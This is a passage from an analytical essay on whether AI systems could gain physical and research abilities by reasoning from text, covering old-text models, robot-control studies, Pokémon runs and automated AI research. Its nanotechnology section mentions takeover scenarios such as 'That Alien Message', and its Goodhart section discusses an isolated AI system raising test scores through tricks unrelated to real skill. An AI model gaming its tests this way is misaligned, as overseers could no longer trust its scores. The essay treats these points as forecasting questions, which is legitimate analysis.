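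### Models trained only on old text

Hassabis's general-relativity test would be the most direct experiment on reasoning from records alone. Several groups have trained models on old text, with modest results so far.

GPT-1900 comes closest to the test. Its developers trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then on physics writing. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to make it reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. One such observation is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough. Providing these observations gives the model a very large hint, because it doesn't have to notice which of thousands of observations matters.

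The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives this early version a physics score of 0.58, the highest it reached during training. Reporting the peak makes any model look somewhat better than it is.

Text from after the cut-off year can also slip into the training data, and this is hard to prevent. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. If a model trained on text up to 1913 can answer questions about later events, later text has leaked into its training data. The check works only if the model can answer questions about earlier events, since a model that couldn't answer any history questions would also seem free of leaks. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

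Levine and colleagues also asked their models to write programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s and was outside their training. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie saw a function that shifts every letter five places forward and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. That is a real inference, though a very small one. These models are also small and learned from badly scanned pages, so we can infer little from their failures about what a stronger reasoner could do with the same books.

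Researchers can also test a modern model on disguised historical examples. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two theories was a genuine reinterpretation of the evidence. One pair was Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's older theory of the aether. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when the names were visible, but only 48 per cent, about the same as guessing, when they were replaced. Even with the names replaced, it got relativity right every time, because the formula reveals which theory it is.

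Most of the model's apparent insight probably came from recognising famous episodes. Familiar names must also help in some other way, because without them its score also fell from 83 to 25 per cent on two episodes the researchers had constructed themselves. The test used only 60 trials per condition and a fairly small model, so it is better evidence of how easily recall can be mistaken for discovery than of what the strongest current systems can infer.

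### Could a machine design nanotechnology without a laboratory?

Several takeover scenarios, including the one in "That Alien Message", depend on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines a few millionths of a millimetre across that build things molecule by molecule. People disagree sharply about whether a superintelligence could design such machines with few or no experiments.

People who think a language model could reach transformative capability by reasoning alone point out that the laws of physics are known and that cells already contain molecular machines made of protein. They ask sceptics to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think. It would be strange to be certain that such a team would fail. The team could choose designs that are easy to calculate and add backups in case some of the calculations were wrong.

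Sceptics who know the chemistry reply that van der Waals forces matter most at this scale, and that simulations that use little compute handle these forces worst. Researchers have calculated detailed recipes for building diamond-like structures, but the reactions went differently in the laboratory. A machine that can't run the reaction can't learn which approximation caused the error. It also can't fully rely on published measurements, since some of them don't replicate. On this view, no amount of further reasoning can replace the missing observations.

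The fingers are a poor comparison for nanotechnology, because known laws determine what molecules will do, while no existing record bears on the fingers. The obstacle there is mostly the amount of computation required. Sceptics can fairly answer that a reasoner who can't do the calculation is just as ignorant as one who lacks the record. The main question is whether better approximations would solve this problem. Programs trained on computationally demanding simulations of crystals also work well for liquids and gases, which is encouraging, but nobody can be sure that they work for an entirely new material until someone makes it.

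Supporters sometimes add that a clever enough team could have designed the aeroplane from the records of 1900. Sceptics call this hindsight, because we know there was a route from 1900 to the aeroplane but not whether there is one from today's tools to nanomachines.

Protein design gives a rough idea of how much a laboratory would help. About a fifth of Claude's designs for binding proteins worked. Suppose a nanomachine needs ten new parts, and each design has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten work on the first try is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If a laboratory tests 20 designs for each part, the chance of finding a working version of every part is (1 − 0.8²⁰)¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

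Better reasoning would help as well. If 90 per cent of designs worked, all ten parts would work first time in about one attempt out of three. With 100 parts, the chance would fall to about one in 38,000, even assuming that the parts fitted together. A machine with no laboratory would need almost perfect predictions, but much less accurate predictions would be enough if it could order a few hundred tests.

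## Whether knowledge turns into physical skill

A machine that orders a few hundred tests still needs people to carry them out. Many who accept the "figure out the rest" argument expect this dependence to be brief. Aschenbrenner, for example, thinks automated researchers will solve robotics within a few years if people haven't done it first. That would require turning knowledge about movement into physical skill.

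In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished *knowing that* something is true from *knowing how* to do something. Riding a bicycle is a common example. A rider who starts to tip over has to steer towards the side she is falling to, and the physics is simple. If the bicycle leans at an angle *θ* and moves at a speed *v*, the turn that stops it falling further has a radius of

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*)

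where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Most cyclists have never seen this formula, and someone who memorises it will still fall off on the first try.

Ryle argued that skill can't consist of consulting rules. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, so it would need another rule, and so on without end. Some philosophers reply that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of factual knowledge, the knowledge that *this* is a way to ride, held in a practical form that can guide the body. They may be right, but reading about bicycles doesn't supply that practical form.

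The formula for balancing a bicycle is more useful to a machine than to a person. A person can't use an equation to control her muscles directly, but a program can measure the lean, calculate the turn and move the handlebars a hundred times a second. A system that writes software can therefore turn facts into skill in a way that people can't. This works only to the extent that anyone can write the skill down, and nobody has a similar formula for folding a shirt.

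### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Moravec, Brooks and other researchers noticed that reasoning, which people find hard, needed very little computation, while seeing and moving, which people find easy, needed enormous amounts. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

In *Common misconceptions about the complexity in robotics vs AI*, robotics researcher harimus (2024) uses the example of picking up a mug of coffee to illustrate how hard it is to put a physical skill into instructions. Someone could write instructions to move the right hand forward so many centimetres, then close the finger and thumb. But the instructions have to change if the mug is full, if another object is in the way, or if spilled honey has stuck the mug to the table. A person adjusts to all of these while reading a newspaper. A programmer can add a rule for each, but there are soon too many variations to manage.

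Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined sensing and movement for far longer than abstract thought, which is perhaps 100,000 years old. People do the older tasks so well that they don't notice how hard they are.

Erdil uses a version of the argument to predict which tasks should be hard for machines. If nearly everyone is about equally good at a task, evolution has probably optimised people for it, so a machine should have difficulty reaching human level. Barnett's example is assembling flat-pack furniture, which most people can do and few do brilliantly. Chess ability, by contrast, varies widely. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing and software quality to go from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so such a wide range of ability suggests that evolution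 never optimised people for chess.

Erdil grants that his rule has counterexamples, and language seems to me an important one. Nearly every adult speaks fluently, so by his rule fluent conversation should have been hard for machines. It was hard for decades, until developers trained large networks on trillions of words. So another explanation of Moravec's paradox is that people have recorded what they say but not what their fingers do. Both explanations predict that robots will lag behind chatbots, but they differ on how long the lag might last, because a shortage of records can end quickly if somebody starts recording.

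Patel raised a different objection when he interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu. He said that humans differ from other animals in their ability to form a long-term plan in an unfamiliar place and carry it out. Because that ability evolved recently, Moravec's reasoning implies that AI should acquire it soon. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals and have sophisticated control of their bodies, and that an AI system with an animal's abilities might already amount to AGI. If he is right that culture and language explain most of the human advantage, because they let people learn from one another, then language models have started with the abilities that evolved last.

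Experience with remote-controlled robots supports Moravec's view that the robot's body isn't the main obstacle. harimus worked with a cheap robot that had few sensors and no sense of touch. A beginner wearing a virtual-reality headset could use it to do a shop-work task within a couple of minutes, but automating the same task was very difficult.

### Knowing the way out of a cave

Video games test whether a model can act on what it knows without requiring it to move a body, since pressing a button takes no dexterity. In early 2025, a Claude model playing Pokémon got stuck in the Mount Moon cave, even though it could explain how to leave and could control the game one button at a time.

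In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey of Anthropic said he set up the project, in which Claude played *Pokémon Red*, to see how it handled very long tasks. After more than a month and several attempts, Claude had not finished the game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, *Pokémon Blue*, in May 2025, but with more help from its harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

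Later versions of Claude got past Mount Moon but became stuck elsewhere. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.5 spent weeks in an office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor that it needed. It took about 50,000 reasoning steps there, more than in the whole game up to that point. Opus 4.6 reached the final cave much faster, then spent months there, unable to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

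Eyesight may not fully explain the difference between Opus 4.7 and its predecessors. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and the earlier models apparently couldn't, but one viewer who had followed the runs closely wrote that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that a tile looked different and dismissed it as decoration. A child looking for somewhere to push a boulder would try the odd tile first. If the viewer is right, Opus 4.6 had the information it needed but didn't connect it to the task.

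It therefore took over a year and several new models to get from explaining the game to finishing it. The win is only modest evidence about general ability, because the models had memorised parts of published walkthroughs and the harness kept changing. Opus 4.7 had tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and could press more buttons per turn. Anthropic has since showcased a vision-only run on its launch page for Claude Fable 5. qingze reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Hershey's published starter program had also given Claude information read directly from the game's memory.

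### Planning a brass part

Text lacks some of the physical knowledge a model needs, even when the task is only to write a plan. In April 2025 Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who had machined prototype rocket-engine parts, described a test he had been giving new models. He showed them a drawing of a fairly simple brass part and asked how to make it with standard machine tools.

Most of the models misread the drawing. Gemini 2.5 Pro read it much better but still wrote a poor plan. The part was long and thin, so it would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool unless the machinist supported it, and the plan didn't account for this. The proposed clamping methods also wouldn't have held the part.

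A machinist learns about vibration by hearing it and by ruining parts, but engineering textbooks cover the physics of a bending rod, so the model could in principle have worked out the danger from what it had read. Its failure seems closer to the one in the boulder puzzle than to a gap in its knowledge. The test was one person's assessment of one part, and the models tested are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how a current system would do.

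### Language models in robot bodies

The most detailed test of whether a general-purpose model can control a robot is Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve models from five companies tried to control a range of simulated bodies. The simplest were toys, such as a pendulum to balance and a one-legged hopper. The others were a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, and a robot arm in a kitchen. The researchers also ran less formal trials with a real four-legged robot.

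The models controlled these bodies in four ways:

- In direct control, the model chose each small action itself, such as how hard each motor should turn.
- In programmatic control, it wrote a Python program that read the sensors and moved the robot.
- In reinforcement learning, it designed the rewards and the practice for a separate neural network, which learned to control the robot by trial and error.
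- In policy control, it gave higher-level commands to a network that somebody else had already trained, for example one that could walk.

No model did every task in all four ways, but Berman and colleagues combined most of the results into one normalised average. The lowest score was 0.115, for Claude Opus 4 from 2025, and the highest was 0.389, for Claude Mythos Preview from 2026. None of these models had special training in robotics.

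The average combines methods with very different results. When models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. The newer models reached and grasped objects more often than the older ones before something went wrong. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Several kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted, but Opus 4.6 never righted it when it started on its back.

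Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model generated each decision, an advantage that no real robot has. They did this because controlling the legged robots in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models make between 0.2 and 0.4.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Treat the humanoid as a stiff rod of length *L* standing on one end. If it starts at a small lean *θ*₀, its lean after *t* seconds is approximately

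*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(2*L*/3*g*)

For a rod 1.3 metres long, *τ* is about 0.3 seconds. A lean of 1 degree barely changes in 12 milliseconds, the time between decisions at 83 decisions a second. In a quarter of a second, a typical human reaction time, it grows to about 1.4 degrees, which is still easy to correct. After a full second it is about 14 degrees. If a model takes two and a half seconds to answer, the robot will have fallen before the answer arrives.

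Faster chips could solve that problem, but the models did badly even with the clock stopped. The humanoid results therefore count against the idea that good reasoning automatically brings physical control. Berman and colleagues found further evidence against it when they let the models think for longer. Extra reasoning made little difference to most of the results, and some newer models got worse at the simple tasks, although GPT-5.4 improved at controlling legged robots and Mythos Preview improved at navigation. The researchers concluded that more reasoning alone is unlikely to fix current models' weaknesses in low-level control, and that improvements in vision and in the grasp of three-dimensional space account for more of the progress.

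The arm was a fairer test in one respect, because it is bolted down and can stay still until a model answers. The simulation kept running while the models thought. Much of their difficulty seems to have come from judging where things were. When they could move a small marker over the camera image and ask what was beneath it and how far away it was, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. So a skill that looks like dexterity may depend partly on a measurement that a cheap sensor could supply.

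### Writing a program that has the skill

Models did much better when they could write a control program instead of making every movement themselves. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 all wrote programs that could balance the four-legged robot. This is the approach the bicycle formula suggested. The model works slowly, but the program reacts in milliseconds, and the model only needs to understand balance well enough to write it.

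Many textbook control problems appear in the models' training data, so success on a pendulum problem may come from memory. To check, Berman and colleagues invented TwinFlipper, a game loosely based on pinball in which a player keeps a ball in the air with two flippers. Hitting the ball hard works briefly, but small, careful bounces work much better. All the models played badly when they moved the flippers themselves. Some of the newer ones wrote programs that played considerably better, mostly after seeing their first attempts fail.

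Learning from failure accounted for much of the improvement between generations. On the simple tasks, the newer Claude models rarely started much better than the older ones, but they made better use of the results when they tried again. This fits the second half of premise 3, about learning by available means, better than the first half. This learning also had limits. In one test, the models saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write down all the robot's movements in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded after twenty practice runs.

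Nearly all the models got worse results when they trained a separate network by reinforcement learning than when they wrote a program. GPT-5.4 did consistently train a good TwinFlipper player, the only model to do so. No model trained a network that could get the humanoid off the floor. However, each model had only four hours, a small network and, by default, at most 32 copies of the simulation running at once, while robotics researchers often run thousands. A better-equipped model might succeed, so this failure is weak evidence about what AI systems can teach a robot.

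For walking, the models could also steer a network that someone else had trained, choosing the speed and direction while the network moved the legs. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven navigation tasks. All the models had trouble remembering where they had been, and a compass reading helped all of them. In the real office, no model could walk the robot one full lap of the corridors. Opus 4.6 walked it into a small bin that the model had noticed but judged to be safely off to the left.

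These results give support to both sides. Critics can point out that a model that can write an expert program still can't make a humanoid stand, though toddlers learn to stand without knowing any physics. Supporters can point to a score that more than tripled in about a year without robotics training. I think the supporters' point matters more for a forecast because it shows the direction of change, but the gains were much steadier in high-level commands than in direct motor control.

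Neither side can use the study as evidence about text-only models, because all the models tested could process images. The stronger ones did slightly worse when a written description of the scene replaced the picture. Some of the toy problems needed little or no vision, so a text-only model might solve those.

### Fetching a beach ball

Anthropic's other robotics experiment, *Project Fetch* (2025), randomly split eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed more of the tasks and took about half as long. Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used, couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot.

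In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the commands. The four tasks that both human teams had finished took the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 averaged under ten minutes and needed about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude.

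Those four tasks mostly involved connecting software to a machine, such as reading the camera and the distance sensor. Opus 4.7 still couldn't write a program that brought the ball back. It could walk the dog behind the ball and knock it roughly towards the start, but it couldn't keep correcting the dog's movements as the ball rolled away. People could do that with a hand-held controller after some practice, though the volunteers couldn't write a program to do it either. A researcher with more robotics experience could, so the task was possible with the available equipment. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could do it with more time and better supporting software, but they haven't shown this.

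### What a language model adds to a robot

Developers can also train a language model to control a robot directly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

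RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, shows how a language model can control a robot. It divides the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper travels sideways, into 256 steps and numbers each step. If the gripper can travel five centimetres in either direction, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. A movement then becomes a short string of numbers, which a language model can learn to predict just as it predicts words. A program turns the numbers back into motion.

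The earlier training helped the robot handle unfamiliar situations. RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of trials with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that weren't in its robot data, compared with 32 per cent for DeepMind's previous system. It could also follow instructions that needed some general knowledge, such as picking a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer. But its developers reported that learning from the Internet had not given it any kinds of movement beyond those in its robot data. When it recognised a new object, it could apply a grasp it had already learned.

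RT-2 learned which object to pick up and why from text and pictures, and it learned how to pick things up from recordings of robots. It is an old system by now, but this split is close to what one would expect if knowing facts and knowing how to do things were largely separate.

Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. The VLA proposed each movement of a kitchen arm, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it. All the language models did far better with MolmoAct than alone, but on familiar tasks they all did worse than MolmoAct did unsupervised. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled the VLA too often.

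The researchers then designed three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. It did somewhat better with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 as a supervisor, and with Mythos Preview it solved a significant share of the trials. Each model had only 36 trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that general reasoning can extend an existing physical skill to new tasks, even when it can't produce the skill from nothing.

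### How much has to come from real robots

If recordings of robots supply the missing skill, the pace of progress depends on how quickly developers can collect them. As Aschenbrenner pointed out, developers have no stock of recordings comparable to the text on the Internet.

Developers have looked for substitutes for real robot data, including simulations, videos of people doing chores, and hand-held grippers that people use while a camera records them. In his essay "Sporks of AGI", Sergey Levine, a roboticist who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, compares these substitutes to sporks, which can be used as a spoon or a fork but aren't very good as either. He argues that they can supplement real robot data but can't replace it.

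He argues that substitutes help only where the model treats them and the real thing as the same situation. A more capable model is better at telling them apart. It can distinguish a human hand from a metal gripper, so it may learn what hands do without applying this to grippers. Developers can hide the difference, for example by removing the hand from the picture, but this also removes information that a capable model could have used. On this view, substitutes become less useful and real data more useful as models improve.

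One reader replied that the best thing to train on is obviously the thing itself, and that what matters is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player develops most of her strokes in drills and then needs only some real matches. Another reader noted that language models work in many languages and share what they learn between them. The models can tell French from English, so recognising a difference doesn't have to prevent learning from carrying over. In a small example from Wu and colleagues, Dutch ratings improved a model's English ones. Levine's company works on real robot data, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, though he presumably chose that business because he already believed the argument.

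The roboticist Eric Jang used to agree that robots would need enormous amounts of their own data. He thought a capable home robot would take millions of hours of recordings of people remotely operating robots in customers' homes. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), he explains why he changed his mind. Developers first found that data from one type of robot helped train another, then that data from hand-held grippers helped, and most recently that first-person video of people did too. A model can learn broadly from such data and then learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of that robot's own data.

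He estimates that robotics companies in 2026 use millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers, and tens of thousands of hours from remotely operated robots. If each amount is a tenth of the one before, real robots provide about 1 per cent of the total. For a polished demonstration on one machine, the companies add only a few hours recorded on that machine.

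This is evidence against a strong reading of Levine's argument, but less so against the weaker claim that some real data is essential, since by Jang's account every company still uses it. Jang reports how much data companies collect but gives no success rates that would show how much another million hours improves performance. He expects researchers to be able to measure this soon by checking how well models predict recorded movements that were not in their training data. This test is cheap because it doesn't need a robot, but predicting a recorded movement isn't the same as recovering after a plate slips.

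His figures do suggest that the shortage of records could end fairly quickly. If a company wanted another five million hours of first-person video and paid 10,000 people to wear cameras for eight hours a day, they would finish in 63 working days. The AI system wouldn't need a body, but its skill would come from people who have bodies. It would not have worked out physical skill by reasoning, though this approach may be quick enough to satisfy premise 4.

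Jang also says that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are starting to do robot tasks "quite competently" without any examples. Both are newer than the models Berman and colleagues tested, so the 5.5 per cent success rate in direct control may already be out of date. Jang predicts that two or three general-purpose home robots will go on sale in October 2027, followed soon by a dozen or more competitors.

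He doesn't expect the first ones to be very useful. They may fold laundry and put things away for a few thousand enthusiasts. Reliability will be part of the difficulty, and harimus thinks it matters far more for robots than for chatbots, because a chatbot's wrong answer may be harmless and even funny, while a robot electrician that cuts the wrong wire is dangerous. If tidying a kitchen means picking up 50 objects and the robot handles each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will tidy the kitchen without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time. To raise that to 95 per cent, it could mishandle only about one object in a thousand.

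## Whether AI research inside data centres could supply the missing abilities

A system that can't tidy a kitchen might still design a successor that quickly learns to. This is the most specific version of the "figure out the rest" argument. The only skill the system needs at the start is AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments on computers, so a company could do most of it inside a data centre.

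*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story about a fictional company, in roughly these steps:

1. AI systems take over programming in early 2027.
2. Thousands of copies run experiments on AI methods. They also write training exercises for skills that the systems still lack, such as judging which experiments are worth running.
3. The copies discover methods with better *sample efficiency*, meaning that a system learns more from each example.
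4. A system that learns this efficiently becomes better than people at everything else by the end of 2027.

The scenario's authors have since revised their dates, but the argument doesn't depend on a particular year. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as influential forecasts that AI will reach superintelligence by improving itself.

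This version relies on the second half of premise 3, about learning by available means, and adds a reason to think the learning would be fast.

### Practice, and records of the wrong kind

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026, Reed argues that step 4 doesn't follow from the others. He thinks companies could automate AI research completely and still not get a system that can cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company.

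His first claim is that AI systems get good at what they practise. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on purpose-built, automatically marked exercises. Mechanize, the company Erdil and Besiroglu founded, builds such exercises. It says one engineer spends about a week on each, to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed asks whether anyone expects to reach superintelligence by solving one week-long problem after another.

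But writing an exercise is mostly software engineering, which the systems in step 2 can already do. Ten thousand automated engineers could write 10,000 exercises in that week. Deciding what to reward is harder, since an exercise in negotiation is useless if its author can't tell a good deal from a bad one.

Reed's second claim is that existing records seldom help with this. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, which is both the product of their work and a record of it. For most other jobs, the Internet has descriptions, advice and commentary but no record of the steps. Reed compares training a language model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games, which would teach it to write like a commentator. Similarly, he says, a model that could predict every word of a presidential biography still wouldn't have learned how to become president.

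He suggests imagining how well AI would write software if the Internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most tasks are now in the position software would have been in without the Internet. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a system that learns a thousand times more from each example needs examples to learn from.

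The chess comparison supports Reed less than it seems to. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. A system that had read only commentary could probably work out the rules, write a chess program and learn the same way. *Dominion*, a card game that Reed says Claude writes about much better than it plays, also has public rules that a computer can run, so the same approach would probably work there.

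The comparison holds for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. No one can program a realistic electorate or set of business rivals, so a system can't practise against them in private. Reed's third claim is therefore that most of the missing data can't be simulated. One reason is that some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until people act. The other is that a system shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether it was improving.

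### When the test becomes the target

The second reason is an application of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Reed uses the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

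His example is SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass the automatic grading. A company could therefore raise its models' scores without getting more usable fixes.

A simple calculation shows how much damage a flawed test can do. Suppose a company builds many candidate successors and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of real skill and a knack for that particular test, and the two vary independently along bell curves. If *σ*ₛ and *σ*ₖ are the standard deviations of skill and knack, the part of the winner's lead that reflects real skill is on average

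*σ*ₛ² / (*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ₖ²)

Half of the top scorer's lead on the test reflects real skill if candidates' skill and their knack for the test vary equally, but only a tenth does if the knack's standard deviation is three times that of skill. Choosing by the test is then wasteful, but the chosen successor is still better on average than the other candidates.

Reed's argument depends on a worse failure than this. He argues that an isolated system's scores would keep rising while its abilities outside the laboratory hardly changed, which he calls a "Goodhart Singularity". That could happen if the system learned more and more ways to raise its score that had nothing to do with the skill being tested. A company can guard against this by writing new tests and keeping them secret, but only in fields where someone at the company knows what success looks like. Reed asks how one Claude model could know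 from only a score on a become-president test that it had made the next one better at becoming president. He adds, crediting the writer Scott Alexander, that the only informative test of the ability to run a restaurant is opening one.

### Learning after leaving the data centre

One reply is that the successor needn't know everything in advance. People do well in unfamiliar places because they learn as they go, an ability AI researchers call *continual learning*. The automated researchers could try to build a system that learns this way much faster.

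Reed doubts that AI research done in isolation inside data centres could supply the missing abilities. To choose between two learning methods, the researchers would need to test them on a varied set of real problems. He points out that evolution had such a set when it produced human learning.

The appeal to evolution also supports the other side, because people learned chemistry even though evolution did not select them for it. A method can therefore work well on problems that were not used to select it.

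A data centre can also provide more variety than Reed allows. Researchers could test a learning method on thousands of video games, invented programming languages, simulated machines and branches of mathematics, each unfamiliar to the system. If one method needs 1,000 attempts to learn a typical new task and another needs ten, the second is probably the better learner in general. But in all these tasks the results come quickly, the marking is reliable, and the system can start again after a failure. Someone running a hospital gets slow and ambiguous results and can't restart it. Researchers could add delays and errors to the marking, but they would be guessing which ones matter.

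If the method does work outside, the system would still need to leave the data centre to use it, as Reed says, but perhaps not for long. Suppose a job produces one result a week and a system needs 10,000 results to learn it. A single copy would take 192 years, but a thousand copies working for different firms and sharing what they learned would take ten weeks. If better methods reduced the number needed to 100, a hundred copies would finish in a week. Jobs that take years to produce a result would still be slow to learn. The firms would also have to agree to share their data, and Reed thinks the need for their agreement will give them a lot of bargaining power.

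Reed concedes in a footnote that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He expects this to be slow and very expensive. According to Jang, robotics companies are already collecting first-person video on a large scale, so the expense hasn't stopped them. Reed's argument is convincing for a system confined to a data centre, but it is weaker as a forecast of speed because he doesn't estimate how much outside experience a much better learner would need.

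### Whether practice in one field helps in another

The disagreement would matter less if practice at programming made models better at everything. Early language models improved at many tasks at once when developers trained them on more text. Reed had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning has the same effect, although companies had used it heavily for well over a year when he wrote. He says that Patel pressed Amodei on this repeatedly in an interview, and that Amodei answered each time with a loose comparison to how early models generalised from text.

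The challenge is fair, but companies have commercial reasons not to publish their best results, so the lack of published results is weak evidence. The robot tests by Berman and colleagues bear on the question indirectly. The models improved a great deal without special training in robotics, so something they learned elsewhere must have helped. That could have been programming practice, but it could also have been better vision or more varied text.

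In the word-rating study by Wu and colleagues, training carried over from one language to another but barely from one form of task to another, even when the subject was the same. The study didn't use reinforcement learning, but if reinforcement learning works similarly, practice on software tasks should help most with other tasks that have clear instructions and results that can be judged quickly, and might do little for a job such as settling a strike.

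### How much of the research AI now does

Full automation of AI research is still some way off, but AI's share of the work is growing quickly. Using a scale from Epoch AI, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research in August, when about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude didn't work fully autonomously on any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

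These figures show who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

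Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development either, as Anthropic itself says. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce a paper, but doing so doesn't require deciding what to study. Anthropic also says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that this might never happen.

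Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from the companies, often from surveys of their own staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, criticises Anthropic's use of such a survey. METR has found that people answering similar surveys judge their own productivity poorly. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

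### When progress would feed on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

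- The return to research, or how much faster methods improve when research effort grows. *Algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has too, so the return is about 1.
- The proportional increase in research effort that comes from each extra point of capability. Call this *r*.
- The response of capability to efficiency, which is about 6.5. At this rate, tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

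Progress sustains its own acceleration if

1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1

so *r* has to exceed about 0.15, or 15 per cent more research effort per point. The seven points from a tripling of efficiency would then multiply research effort by about 2.7. That is close to the threefold increase needed to make up for the next tripling being harder.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how near the world is to this threshold by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. The older one came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Meeting the threshold of 15 per cent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

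This makes it unlikely that AI progress was feeding on itself over that period as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because 9 per cent is an average and the benefit per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. The other inputs are also rough, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In a METR (2026) research note, two of them list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing. They find none of the evidence overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

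A shortage of computing would be a particular problem for a data centre cut off from the economy. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improved methods pay off only in very large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is

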